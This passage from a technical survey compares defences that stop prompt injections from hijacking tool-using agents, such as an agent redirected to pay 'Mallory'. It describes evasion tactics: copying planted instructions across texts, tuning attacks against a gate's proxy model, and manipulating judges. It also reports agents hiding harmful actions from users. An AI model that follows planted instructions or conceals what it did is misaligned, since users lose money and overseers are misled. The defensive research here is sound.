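| Both planted emails | 0.02 | 3.81 |
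| The user's request | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Each planted email scores almost nothing because the other still causes the payment when one is removed. The user's request scores 20 times as high as either email, so a gate that removes one text at a time would approve the payment to Mallory. Removing both emails together reveals their effect, but the gate would first have to find the right pair. With forty texts, there are 780 pairs to test, and 9,880 groups of three.

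Shapley values handle this case better. If the request stays in place, the email added first raises the log-probability by 3.78, and the one added second raises it by 0.02. Each email's average over the two orders is 1.90, well above the request's leave-one-out score.

Kim and colleagues argue that influence tends to concentrate in one place when an attacker splits an instruction across several texts. Copying the whole instruction into several texts is much easier, since anyone who can send the agent one email can usually send two.

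Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, measured how much repeating an injected instruction weakens attribution. They inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in long stories, meeting transcripts and collections of Wikipedia paragraphs, which averaged 10,000 to 18,000 words. Each method then had to name the five 100-word passages that had led Llama 3.1 8B to give the attacker's answer. Only 17% to 21% of the passages named by leave-one-out contained any injected text. For a gradient method, the figure was 5% to 8%.

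A very simple test gave the model one passage at a time and measured the probability of the attacker's answer, and 94% to 98% of the passages it flagged were malicious. But when Wang and colleagues planted two texts that worked only if GPT-4o-mini combined them, the test found only 14% of the malicious passages. The models in these experiments answered questions or summarised text, so the exact rates may not apply to an agent that makes payments, but the reason leave-one-out failed applies to any model.

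### Searching in groups

TracLLM, proposed by Wang and colleagues, scores groups of passages instead of testing every passage separately. To pick out five passages from 200, it starts by scoring eight groups of 25. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the halves, and repeats this until each remaining group is a single passage. A group containing a planted instruction tends to score highly, so the search can discard most of the document early.

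TracLLM scores each text with three methods: Shapley values, leave-one-out and testing the text on its own. It doubles the leave-one-out score, then takes the highest of the three. For the Shapley score, it averages only the largest 20% of a text's contributions across the random orders. A text added after another copy of itself contributes almost nothing, and including those small contributions would lower the average.

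With five copies of the instruction, 94% to 98% of the passages TracLLM named were correct. For ordinary Shapley sampling, the figure was 68% to 79% with five random orders and 93% to 98% with 20. Much of the difference may be due to chance in the ordering, because a copy earns most of its credit when it arrives before the other four. That happens one time in five, so a particular copy has a 33% chance of never coming first in five random orders, but about a 1% chance in 20.

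TracLLM also found 95% of the malicious passages in the test where the attack depended on two texts together. In another experiment with three copies, Wang and colleagues removed the five passages TracLLM had identified, which cut the attacks' success rate from 77%–96% to 0%–3%. If an attacker plants more copies than the search is set to find, the software can delete the ones it has found and search again until the output changes. With ten copies, this took about two rounds on average.

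Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every responsible text if either any one of them is enough to produce the output or all of them are necessary. The proof assumes that the Shapley values are exact and that TracLLM searches for at least as many texts as are responsible. The experiments estimated the Shapley values from samples, so the proof doesn't guarantee their results.

The main drawback for a gate is time. TracLLM took six to eleven minutes per output on a server with four A100 processors, and Wang and colleagues recommend it for work such as investigating an attack after it happens. A gate could remove all the outside text at once, which takes only one extra evaluation and gives the two planted emails their joint score of 3.81. But this would also remove the banking tool's result, which contains Alice's account number. Without it, the model would almost never make her legitimate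 payment, so the gate would flag that result as the cause.

### CausalArmor

When the agent proposes a privileged action, CausalArmor has a smaller model, called the proxy, calculate the action's probability with the full record, without the request, and without each tool result in turn. CausalArmor divides each leave-one-out score by the number of tokens in the action and flags a tool result if

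$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau,$$

where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the tool result's score, $\bar\Delta_U$ the request's score and $\tau$ a setting that makes the gate stricter as it rises. By default $\tau$ is zero, so the gate flags any tool result that outscores the request. Dividing by length makes no difference at that setting, because it shrinks both scores equally.

Another language model then rewrites the flagged text, with instructions to remove commands and keep the relevant facts. CausalArmor hides the agent's later reasoning, as in the landlord case, and the agent chooses again. When Kim and colleagues left that reasoning visible in their tests, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. The published algorithm executes the new action without scoring it again, so a cautious builder might add a second check.

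In the example with two planted emails, CausalArmor would clear the transfer if the emails arrived in separate tool results. Raising $\tau$ doesn't help much because, ignoring the length adjustment, it would have to be just under 0.4 to flag the emails, and at 0.41 the gate would begin to flag harmless texts that score zero. If one inbox search returned both emails, CausalArmor would treat them as a single text and flag them.

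The proxy saves time and works with agents whose providers don't reveal probabilities, but it has to respond to planted text as the agent does. Suppose the message manipulates the agent but not the proxy. The proxy might give the transfer to Mallory a probability of 0.001 with the full input, 0.001 with the message removed, and 0.0005 with the request removed. The message then scores zero and the request 0.69, so the gate approves the payment. A proxy that resists prompt injection better than the agent can therefore be a worse detector.

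Kim and colleagues tested several proxies with Gemini-3-Pro as the agent. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. They also cite evidence from *AttriBoT* (2024) that leave-one-out scores correlate at 0.94 between models that differ tenfold in size. *AttriBoT* also found that smaller proxies give scores less faithful to the larger model. A high average correlation is reassuring for ordinary text, but an attacker would look for inputs on which the two models' scores differ. Kim and colleagues warn that anyone who knows which proxy a gate uses could tune an attack against it on their own computer, and they advise builders to keep the proxy secret or change it regularly.

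They also derive a limit on the risk. Over $T$ steps, with $M$ possible malicious actions,

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}.$$

The first assumption is that, without the cleaned text, the agent gives the right action a log-probability at least $\beta$ higher than any malicious one. The second is that adding the cleaned text widens this gap by at least $\gamma$. The total gap is then at least $\beta + \gamma$, and the upper limit on the risk of a malicious action falls exponentially as this total grows. With ten steps, five malicious actions and a total gap of 12, the risk is at most 0.03%. With a gap of 6, it is at most 12%.

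The bound applies only after successful cleaning, so it doesn't help with false clearance. If the gate flags nothing, no text is cleaned, so $\gamma$ cannot be positive, and the agent already prefers the malicious action. Kim and colleagues support their assumptions with the agents' good performance on ordinary tasks and with plots showing that cleaning sharply lowers the planted text's influence. This is reasonable evidence that cleaning usually works on their attacks, but they don't measure $\gamma$ for every malicious action.

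### AttriGuard

AttriGuard keeps the outside text and tries to take away its power to give orders. The quantity it aims to estimate looks much like a leave-one-out score:

$$\log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of a tool call $c$ in the real run and $p^{(0)}(c)$ its probability if the outside text still supplied facts but could no longer steer the agent.

AttriGuard uses a language model to rewrite each new tool result, turning code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into reports of what the text states. At a stricter setting, the model also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The agent then chooses its next step again using the rewritten results. AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions the same in this replay, because small harmless differences would otherwise build up until the replay was no longer comparable to the original run.

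Most commercial models don't provide the probabilities in the formula, so AttriGuard checks whether the call reappears in the replay. If the replay doesn't use the same function, the gate blocks the call. If the function and arguments both match, the gate allows it. If only the function matches, a judge sees the user's task, the proposed call and the replay's version, and decides whether the proposed call fits the task. The judge is useful because an agent may word an email slightly differently each time. Removing the judge lowered utility in one test from 70.6% to 64.7%.

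AttriGuard is less sensitive to copies than CausalArmor because it weakens every outside text at once. Alice's payment can also pass, since the rewritten banking record still includes her account number. But AttriGuard checks only whether a call reappears, not how much its probability changed. If the rewriting cut a call's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the call would still be the agent's most likely choice and would pass.

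An attacker would target the defense's assumption that rewriting can separate orders from facts. In tests by He and colleagues, the attack success rate on GPT-4.1-mini was 12.2% when they only flattened code-like structures, and zero when they also rewrote the commands. Text that still steers the agent after rewriting would make the bad call appear in both runs. The attacker might also try to make a changed recipient look like harmless variation to the judge.

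### MELON

MELON removes the user's request and checks whether the agent still takes the same action. If it does, something in the outside text the agent read probably caused the action.

Deleting the request led to the arbitrary calls described earlier, so Zhu and colleagues replace it with a neutral task that normally needs no tools, such as summarising the content. They also tell the agent to follow any instructions it finds, which helps expose planted ones. MELON joins all the tool results into one block, removes the agent's earlier actions and adds two worked examples.

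The gate compares the real run's tool calls with every call from this masked run. It stores the masked run's calls because the two runs may reach the planted instruction at different times. The real agent might finish the user's task first, while the masked agent has no other task. MELON turns each call into a short description, converts these into vectors and stops the agent if a vector from each run have a similarity above 0.8. It compares only the calls because the surrounding text can differ even when both runs carry out the same attack. Comparing whole responses instead raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 0.95% to 17.3%.

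Planting copies of the malicious text doesn't hide an attack from MELON, because the masked run removes the user's request but keeps all the planted texts. In the example with two emails, the transfer still has a probability of 0.60 without the request, so the masked agent would probably propose it, and the gate would then stop it.

MELON is weaker against attacks that depend on the user's request. For example, if planted text only changes the recipient of a payment the user requested, the masked agent has no payment to redirect, so it may not make a matching call. An attacker who knew about MELON would try to plant text that works only in combination with the user's task, and adaptive attacks have beaten MELON far more often than fixed ones.

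Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Of these, 48 worked through the agent's written reply, which the gate doesn't check. In another ten, the real agent used information it already had, while the masked agent called tools to fetch it again, so the calls didn't match. The rest involved invented information or calls to functions that didn't exist.

The paper also proposes running $n$ masked tests with different neutral tasks and averaging their similarity scores. If harmless actions average $\mu_B$ and the threshold is $\theta$, the false alarm rate is at most

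$$e^{-2n(\theta - \mu_B)^2}.$$

A similar formula gives an upper limit on the chance of missing an attack. With $n = 100$, a threshold of 0.5 and averages of 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for attacks, both limits are about 0.0003. The paper gives 0.00018, which doesn't match its formula. These limits hold only if the tests are independent, but the tests all use the same model and outside text, so a message that gets past one neutral task may well get past the others. A hundred extra model runs per step would also be impractical for most agents.

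### Results and costs on fixed attacks

Two research teams tested these gates on Gemini-2.5-Flash using AgentDojo's standard attack, which presents the planted instruction as an important message from the user. Each arrow goes from the undefended agent's result to the defended agent's, and utility is measured on tasks without an attack.

| Gate | Tested by | Attack success rate | Utility | Running time |
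|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Kim and colleagues | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.3 times |
| MELON | Kim and colleagues | 32.5% → 0.5% | 53.6% → 49.5% | 2.2 times |
| AttriGuard | He and colleagues | 33.0% → 0.0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 2.8 times |
| MELON | He and colleagues | 33.0% → 0.2% | 57.6% → 54.4% | 1.4 times |

The teams' running times aren't comparable because Kim and colleagues measured runs without an attack, while He and colleagues measured attacked runs, which MELON often cuts short. AttriGuard's gain in utility is also hard to credit to the gate itself, because it was measured on only 92 tasks and AttriGuard also tells the agent how to group its tool calls.

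CausalArmor adds little overhead on ordinary tasks because it cleans text only after flagging it. Under attack, the Gemini-2.5-Flash agent with CausalArmor took 1.8 to 2.0 times as long as the undefended agent. Stronger agents lost more utility, with Claude 4 Sonnet falling from 89.4% to 82.5% and Gemini-3-Pro from 92.8% to 86.6%. On DoomArena, where the attacker tailors its text to the conversation, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate against Gemini-3-Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%.

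AttriGuard also stopped all four fixed attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, but utility fell from 59.8% to 54.3%. The drop was about 20 percentage points on travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. He and colleagues think the model chose its calls less consistently on long tasks, so legitimate calls did not reappear in the replay.

In Zhu and colleagues' own tests, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks on GPT-4o from 16.1% to 0.2%. It also lowered utility from 80.4% to 68.0% and roughly doubled the number of model calls. MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 ordinary tasks, and in all nine the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues consider these real security risks, but MELON would still block the agent when a user wants a to-do list completed.

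MELON's results on Llama 3.3 70B differed sharply between teams. Zhu and colleagues report that MELON cut the average attack success rate from 28.5% to 1.3%, while He and colleagues found that it cut the rate only from 15.5% to 10.5%. The teams used different sets of attacks and test cases, which may explain part of the gap. But both tested an attack that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, and MELON let through 1.3% of these attacks in one study and 7.3% in the other. A builder who adopts one of these gates should therefore repeat even the fixed-attack tests on their own agent.

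## Asking a judge what caused the action

A removal test can show that the bank's record influenced a transfer, but its score does not distinguish an account number from an order to pay. A judge can make that distinction because it reads the text. Builders use judges in three ways. They ask the agent why it acted, ask a separate model which text led to the action, or give a separate model the log of several cooperating agents and ask which one was responsible. These methods don't require rerunning the agent, so the judge gives an opinion about the cause without measuring it.

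### The agent's own account

Asking the payment agent why it wants to pay Mallory takes only one more model call. The reply is hard to trust because, as He and colleagues warn, a hijacked model can justify itself convincingly. Self-explanations are also doubtful without an attack. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that they are unlikely to come from genuine introspection and that asking for one may change the decision. A model may also give coherent but misleading reasons because of hallucination, bias or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

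*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example of how an explanation can omit what mattered. A model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains its verdict by saying that staying late seems generous. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the verdict, that word must have influenced the decision, whether or not the model mentions it. Framing can also change an explanation when it shouldn't. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that rewording a model's situation changed the model's reports about its functional state, even though that state stayed the same. An attacker who writes part of the agent's record controls some of the framing.

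Some evidence also favours self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helped another model predict the first model's behaviour. Accuracy rose for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were badly misleading. One model explained its choice in a dilemma about a car and pedestrians, then contradicted that explanation by choosing to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

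Attackers can also try to keep the harmful action out of the agent's account of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, where an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it in its final reply. In one example, the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary to the user. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that such concealment depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after following the injection. For example, an agent that pays Mallory and then finishes summarising the inbox can produce a normal reply.

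An agent's explanation of its action is still useful when it mentions a suspicious email, because the gate can then remove that email and test whether the agent still takes the action. If the explanation mentions only the user's request, the gate should disregard the explanation.

### How attackers manipulate a separate judge

A separate judge has not necessarily been misled by the planted message, but it usually has to read it, so the attacker writes part of the evidence. To get a false clearance, the attacker needs text that makes the agent act but that the judge doesn't flag. A single text's leave-one-out score rises as the text makes the transfer more likely, but a judge's verdict doesn't automatically change in the same way. For example, one sentence can steer the agent into making the transfer while another describes it as routine.

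*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of judges and security. It divides attacks on judges into those that corrupt the judge during training and those that manipulate it in use. The table lists some of the results it collects.

| What the attacker manipulates | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| The judge's training data or weights | Poisoning 1% of the data tripled the scores of the attacker's model. Control of the weights raised them from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. |
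| The written criteria | Accuracy in judging harmlessness fell by up to 27.9%, while results on standard benchmarks stayed normal. |
| The text under review, by adding instructions | Attacks succeeded 27% to 44% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 50% to 68% on open models. |
| The text under review, by automated optimisation | Attacks succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on four open models. |
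| The surface form of the text | Detection of unsafe content fell by 12% on average, and from 71.9% to 3.5% for one judge. |

Most of these judges graded answers or screened content, and several of the models are now old, so the rates may not apply to a current model checking payments. The optimised attacks are still a concern because they transferred between models. Text tuned on Llama 3 8B worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4, so keeping the judge's identity secret may not help much. Judges that give a single text an absolute score were easier to fool than judges that compare two texts, and a gate normally relies on an absolute verdict.

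The attack on written criteria matters for any gate that applies rules. Independent evaluators rated the manipulated criteria more highly than the originals, so a careful reader might approve the manipulated ones. A builder should restrict who can edit the rules and, after every change, rerun a set of the agent's own cases with known answers.

No single defence was reliable. In one study that Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed, attackers got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time. Committees of seven different models did best, cutting attack success to as low as 10–19%. That is still high for a payment system, and each check needs seven model calls. In another study, detectors that looked for unusual text or tested whether the model still followed a known instruction missed 40% to 100% of the optimised attacks. The judge's robustness varied by up to 40 percentage points depending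 on how its prompt was worded, so two gates using the same model can differ greatly in security.

### Unfamiliar attacks, models and topics

A judge can also fail when no attacker is targeting it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges that decide whether a model's reply is harmful. Developers usually validate such judges on familiar kinds of replies, but new attacks can distort a model's writing, models vary in how they write, and some harmful topics are harder to recognise. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five attack methods.

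On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, many of the judges performed close to chance. For unmodified harmful requests, one judge was right on 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold didn't help much. Another judge's AUROC on Llama's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

These figures probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary traffic. To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that another automated judge had marked as harmful, so the sample left out most of the easy refusals. People agreed with that judge only 22% of the time. But attackers also look for hard cases, so the result is a fair warning about judges in adversarial use.

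It also weakens the case for committees. The average of the four judges' scores did not correlate clearly with the human ratings, and on some kinds of request the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. Seven models may catch an injection that fools one of them, but they help less if they tend to make the same mistakes. A builder should check how often that happens before relying on a committee, and test again whenever the agent's model changes.

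### AgentWatcher

AgentWatcher uses attention to pick out a few short passages for the judge to read, to make the judge's task easier. The attention weights can come from a separate model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, when the agent's own are not available. Single attention weights are noisy, so AgentWatcher averages them over a sliding window of ten tokens. It takes the window with the highest average, plus the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, and repeats this until it has three separate passages. This avoids cutting the text into fixed pieces, which could split a planted instruction in two.

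The judge, which Wang and colleagues call the monitor, is a small model fine-tuned on 20,000 examples. One of its written rules defines an injection as text meant to take control away from the original task, and another exempts instructions that the task requires. When the monitor flags an injection, it also copies out the suspected instruction, and the agent stops.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher cut the success rates of two AgentDojo attacks from 22% to 1% and 0%, while utility fell from 73% to 71%. Across seven agent models, no attack success rate exceeded 1% and no model lost more than four percentage points of utility. AgentWatcher also stopped every attack on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks include shopping and managing code on GitHub. The GPT-4o agent completed 48.3% of its tasks there. Wang and colleagues note that harmless instructions in this benchmark can be hard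 to tell from malicious ones.

Each check took 8.2 seconds on an A100 processor. That is tolerable before a bank transfer, but checking all 18 calls in a long travel task would add about two and a half minutes. Wang and colleagues suggest running the monitor only for actions listed as risky.

AgentWatcher's ablation shows that attribution contributed very little on AgentDojo. When the monitor read all the outside text instead of three passages, the attack success rates were still 1% and 0%, and utility was 70% instead of 71%. Replacing AgentWatcher's selection method with log-probability scores or AT2 also made almost no difference. Most of the protection evidently came from the monitor and its rules. Attribution helped somewhat more on longer documents. In a code-completion test, it reduced one attack's success rate from 10% to 3%, but on long government reports the rates were the same with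 and without it.

Another limitation is that the monitor checks whether the selected passages contain an injection, not whether the injection caused the action. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent had only proposed a harmless call to look up a date, but the monitor raised an alarm because the text contained a planted order to send money. Stopping the agent there may be a sensible precaution, but treating the alarm as attribution would wrongly blame the injection for the call. An attacker could also trigger such alarms to block legitimate work, using text that the agent would have ignored.

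The choice of rules also affects utility. Utility fell to 65% with ten rules that a model derived from example data, all describing what counts as an injection. When half the rules described what does not count, utility stayed at 71%. Wang and colleagues also suggest that users could exempt instructions from a source named in the task, such as an email from Alice that the user has asked the agent to read. This would prevent some false alarms, but anyone who took over Alice's mailbox would get the same exemption.

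### Naming the responsible agent in a group

Some systems divide work among several agents, such as one that plans, one that reads email and one that handles banking. When such a system fails, a judge can read the log and name the agent responsible and the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Most tests of this process, called failure attribution, involve ordinary mistakes, so they measure how accurate judges are when no attacker is interfering.

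Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs labelled by experts. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best judge methods in the benchmark's original tests named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Judges on this benchmark already know that the run failed, whereas a gate has the harder task of deciding before the outcome is known.

Newer methods have improved on those results. *AgenTracer* trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on runs with planted faults and on failures that researchers had traced by replaying the run with changes. The judge beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the judge narrow the search to part of the log before it chooses a step, and reports gains of up to 24.27% in step accuracy.

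*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. In one run, a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but another agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. A method that only traced the answer back to its source might attribute the error to the program. Across five sets of failed runs, BLADE identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a judge that read the whole log at once. Tracing the flow of information gave mixed results, while checking its use added 2.4 to 3.4 points.

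Other researchers combine several opinions. *POIROT* (2026) has the agents audit their own group. On a trading system with one planted fault per run, it identified the faulty part in 48% to 67% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 33% to 54% for a single judge. In one version of the procedure, however, the agents followed one another to the same answer. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has several models review a judge's first answer and then vote, and uses the results to train the judge. It reports better accuracy than earlier methods after this training, but the first answer and the vote were both poor on their own.

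### Why the benchmark scores are hard to interpret

Judges score low partly because some of the labels are wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found the same crash in 26 of Who&When's 58 runs from hand-built systems. The model provider's content filter rejected a call, and in nearly all of these runs the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels still attribute each of these failures to an agent, most often the one that browses the web, so a judge that correctly blamed the script would score lower.

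Experts also disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 runs differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. When a language model answered several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different views. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made judges look worse than they are. This is a good defence of using judges as debugging tools, but a weaker defence of using them as gates, because a gate has to act on one answer.

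High scores can also be misleading. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, which researchers made by replaying part of a successful run exactly and then planting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps a run only if the error turns success into failure, so the cause is much more certain than in Who&When. But planting an error can leave traces unrelated to its effect.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found such traces in two of the benchmark's systems. A word-counting classifier that scored each step without seeing the others found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In the 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays text games, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 were right only 56% to 59% of the time.

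Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models on the ALFAgent labels. The models scored almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points. A judge trained on planted injections could likewise learn to recognise how the examples were made. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on the benchmark's single-agent runs as nearly saturated, and such scores need the same test with added reasoning. *AgenTracer*'s result is more convincing in this respect because it trained on one dataset and improved on another.

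AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, is closer to what a gate does. The judge sees the run one turn at a time and must say when something has gone wrong. GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier each named the right turn in 50.3% of 163 failures. But on the failures that arose naturally, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and the classifier 20.0%. GPT-4.1 was probably doing more than spotting giveaway words, but it still missed or misplaced almost half of these failures.

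### Accidents with no culprit

Most payments involve no attack, so a judge must also be able to say that nobody is to blame. Du and Chen tested this with CulpaBench, a set of simulated incidents based on 42 public reports of robot accidents. In 300 of the cases, nobody was responsible, but the judges named a culprit in every run under all three procedures, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

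The judges also struggled when the harm came from a failure to act. In 74 incidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because someone had not ordered a halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the one who should have ordered the halt. Du and Chen used open models from 2024, mainly Qwen2.5-72B, so newer judges may do better.

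AgentWatcher's small loss of utility suggests that judges don't always blame one of the inputs. One likely reason is that AgentWatcher asks whether a passage contains an injection, so the judge can answer no. If the payment agent's judge is asked which email caused a transfer, it may pick one even when the user requested the payment. The builder should include the user's request among the possible causes and test the judge on many legitimate payments.

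### What judges do better than scores

Judges have a clear advantage when a text's meaning matters more than its influence. A leave-one-out score can make the banking tool's result look suspicious, but a judge can recognize that it only states Alice's account number. A judge is also less likely than a leave-one-out test to miss repeated instructions, because one copy is enough to raise an alarm.

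Written rules can also cover attacks that simple restrictions on an agent's actions miss. Wang and colleagues give the example of an email that goes to the right recipient but contains a phishing advertisement. A rule about who may receive email would allow it, but a judge can read the message and object to the advertisement. The user can also check the judge's written reason, although it may be no more faithful than any other explanation from a language model.

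The evidence is mixed on how well judges measure who contributed to an outcome. Du and Chen compared judges with numerical methods using an error score where zero is perfect. On failures in a group of agents solving maths problems, the judge's error was 0.589, compared with 0.408 for a method that changes one message at a time and 0.223 for Shapley values. On CulpaBench's five types of incident, the best judge procedures averaged 0.303, and the two numerical methods averaged 0.433 and 0.452. These results depend on Du and Chen's definition of responsibility, and some of the judges' success was luck. Two types of incident had identical written records, but one had a single culprit and the other had two, so naming one culprit was right only for the first type.

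For the payment agent, a judge is best used for narrow questions about the text, such as whether an invoice contains instructions for the agent. It is less suited to deciding what caused the transfer, which a removal test can check directly. It is reasonable to pause a payment when the judge answers yes, since a mistake usually only delays the payment. A no is weaker evidence, because an attacker would try to get that answer.

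## Checking whether a real cause is also a wrongful one

A gate that identified exactly what caused each payment could still make the wrong decision, because a cause is not always at fault. The banking tool that supplies Alice's account number helps cause her payment, as the user wanted. An attacker can also make an innocent supplier's invoice a real cause of a payment to Mallory. In both cases the attribution is faithful, but acting against the source it identifies would be a mistake.

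### The same payment with the number from another source

Ahad and colleagues tested how changing only the source of a needed value affects the attribution score. They built 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. In one version of each case, the user's request includes the value, such as Alice's account number, and in the other, a legitimate tool returns it. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect stay the same. They scored both versions with CausalArmor's measure, which compares the leave-one-out scores of the request and the outside text, using probabilities from Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

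All 24 cases looked more like attacks under both models when the tool supplied the value. The average shift was 1.18 with Llama (95% interval 1.08 to 1.28) and 1.01 with Gemma (0.88 to 1.15). Llama's shift combined a 0.43 fall in the request's score with a 0.75 rise in the tool's. A further check traced 99.7% of Llama's shift and 96.4% of Gemma's to the value that had moved.

A faithful score has to behave this way, as some invented probabilities for Alice's payment show.

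| | User gives the number | Tool gives the number |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with everything in place | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the request | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Probability without the tool result | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Request's leave-one-out score | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| Tool result's leave-one-out score | 0.12 | 4.50 |
| Tool's score minus request's score | −4.38 | 3.00 |

With a threshold of zero, the gate would approve the payment in the first column and flag the same payment in the second. A more accurate scoring model would not help, because the score correctly shows that the agent got the number from the tool.

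### Comparison with an unauthorised action

Ahad and colleagues also scored actions that used the same function but broke the user's instruction, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorised action looked more like an attack than the authorised action that used the tool's value, by an average of 0.53 with Llama (0.30 to 0.77) and 0.46 with Gemma (0.25 to 0.68). The measure therefore carries information about attacks.

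But the score changed more when the source changed harmlessly than when the action lost its authorisation. The average difference between the two changes was 0.65 with Llama (0.45 to 0.86) and 0.50 with Gemma (0.18 to 0.82). A large jump in the score is therefore poor evidence that an action has become unauthorised, and no single threshold cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions.

The cases vary considerably around the averages. The unauthorised action looked worse in 17 of the 24 cases with Llama and 23 with Gemma. The harmless change moved the score farther in 23 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma. The finding that every harmless change pushed the score towards an attack is more certain than the finding about which change matters more.

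The situation also occurs in ordinary benchmark tasks. Among 29 privileged decisions from 25 harmless tasks, the request was the dominant influence in 75% of the relevant cases where the user had given the needed value, and in 17% of those where the agent had to look it up. The interval for the difference is wide, from 16 to 94 percentage points. Runs by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a difference in the same direction, but their intervals included zero. The sample is too small to show how often deployed agents would have this problem.

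The controlled experiment doesn't show how often an agent would propose unauthorised actions itself, because the researchers chose the actions and had the models score them. It also used a rebuilt version of CausalArmor's measure, which Ahad and colleagues based on the published description because the code was unavailable. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent, the rebuilt gate had an attack success rate of 3.4% and a utility of 51.5%, while Kim and colleagues report 0.6% and 56.3% for the original. The shifts may therefore differ in size in the original system, but their direction is probably the same because it follows from how the score is defined.

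Wrong flags also cause delays. The rebuilt gate intervened in 18 of 26 legitimate decisions and cleaned 53 of the 96 tool results involved. Each intervention took about 2.4 seconds.

### Checking authority as well as influence

Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its legitimate powers at someone else's prompting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection in these terms. It argues that filtering malicious text without limiting the agent's authority treats only the symptom, while limiting authority without tracking untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause.

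*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a gate that keeps separate records of influence and authority. SARA turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted operations, their scope and any values the user supplied. When the agent reads outside text, a separate model call records any action proposed in the text, including its tool and values. SARA also keeps a history of the allowed tool calls that succeeded.

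Once any outside text has proposed an action, SARA reviews every later call that has real side effects. The call must fit the contract and follow from earlier successful steps, and each argument must be supported by the user or the history, or be a harmless default. Alice's account number can pass because it came from a lookup that served the user's task. Mallory's number first appeared in a planted order to pay him, so SARA doesn't accept it just because it appears again in a later search result. The weak point is the step that notes proposed actions, because the full review may never start if that step misses the planted order.

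The paper tested SARA on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with two agent models and four fixed attacks. SARA reduced attack success rates from between 16% and 33% to at most 0.63%. In the same tests, AttriGuard, which gates actions by influence, reduced them to between 0.5% and 1.2%. The two differed more clearly in utility on tasks without an attack, which fell by 6 to 12 percentage points with SARA and 7 to 18 with AttriGuard. This fits the idea that gating by influence interferes with legitimate work, although SARA's developers ran the comparison.

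Removing parts of SARA gives more direct evidence. Removing the history of successful calls, the main source of support for tool-supplied values, cut utility under attack from 63% to 53% on AgentDojo and from 55% to 42% on AgentDyn. Attack success, already below 0.2%, hardly changed. Removing the veto on unsupported arguments raised attack success to 2.5% on AgentDojo and 2.7% on AgentDyn. For a payment agent, this suggests accepting looked-up values but checking each one, especially the recipient's account.

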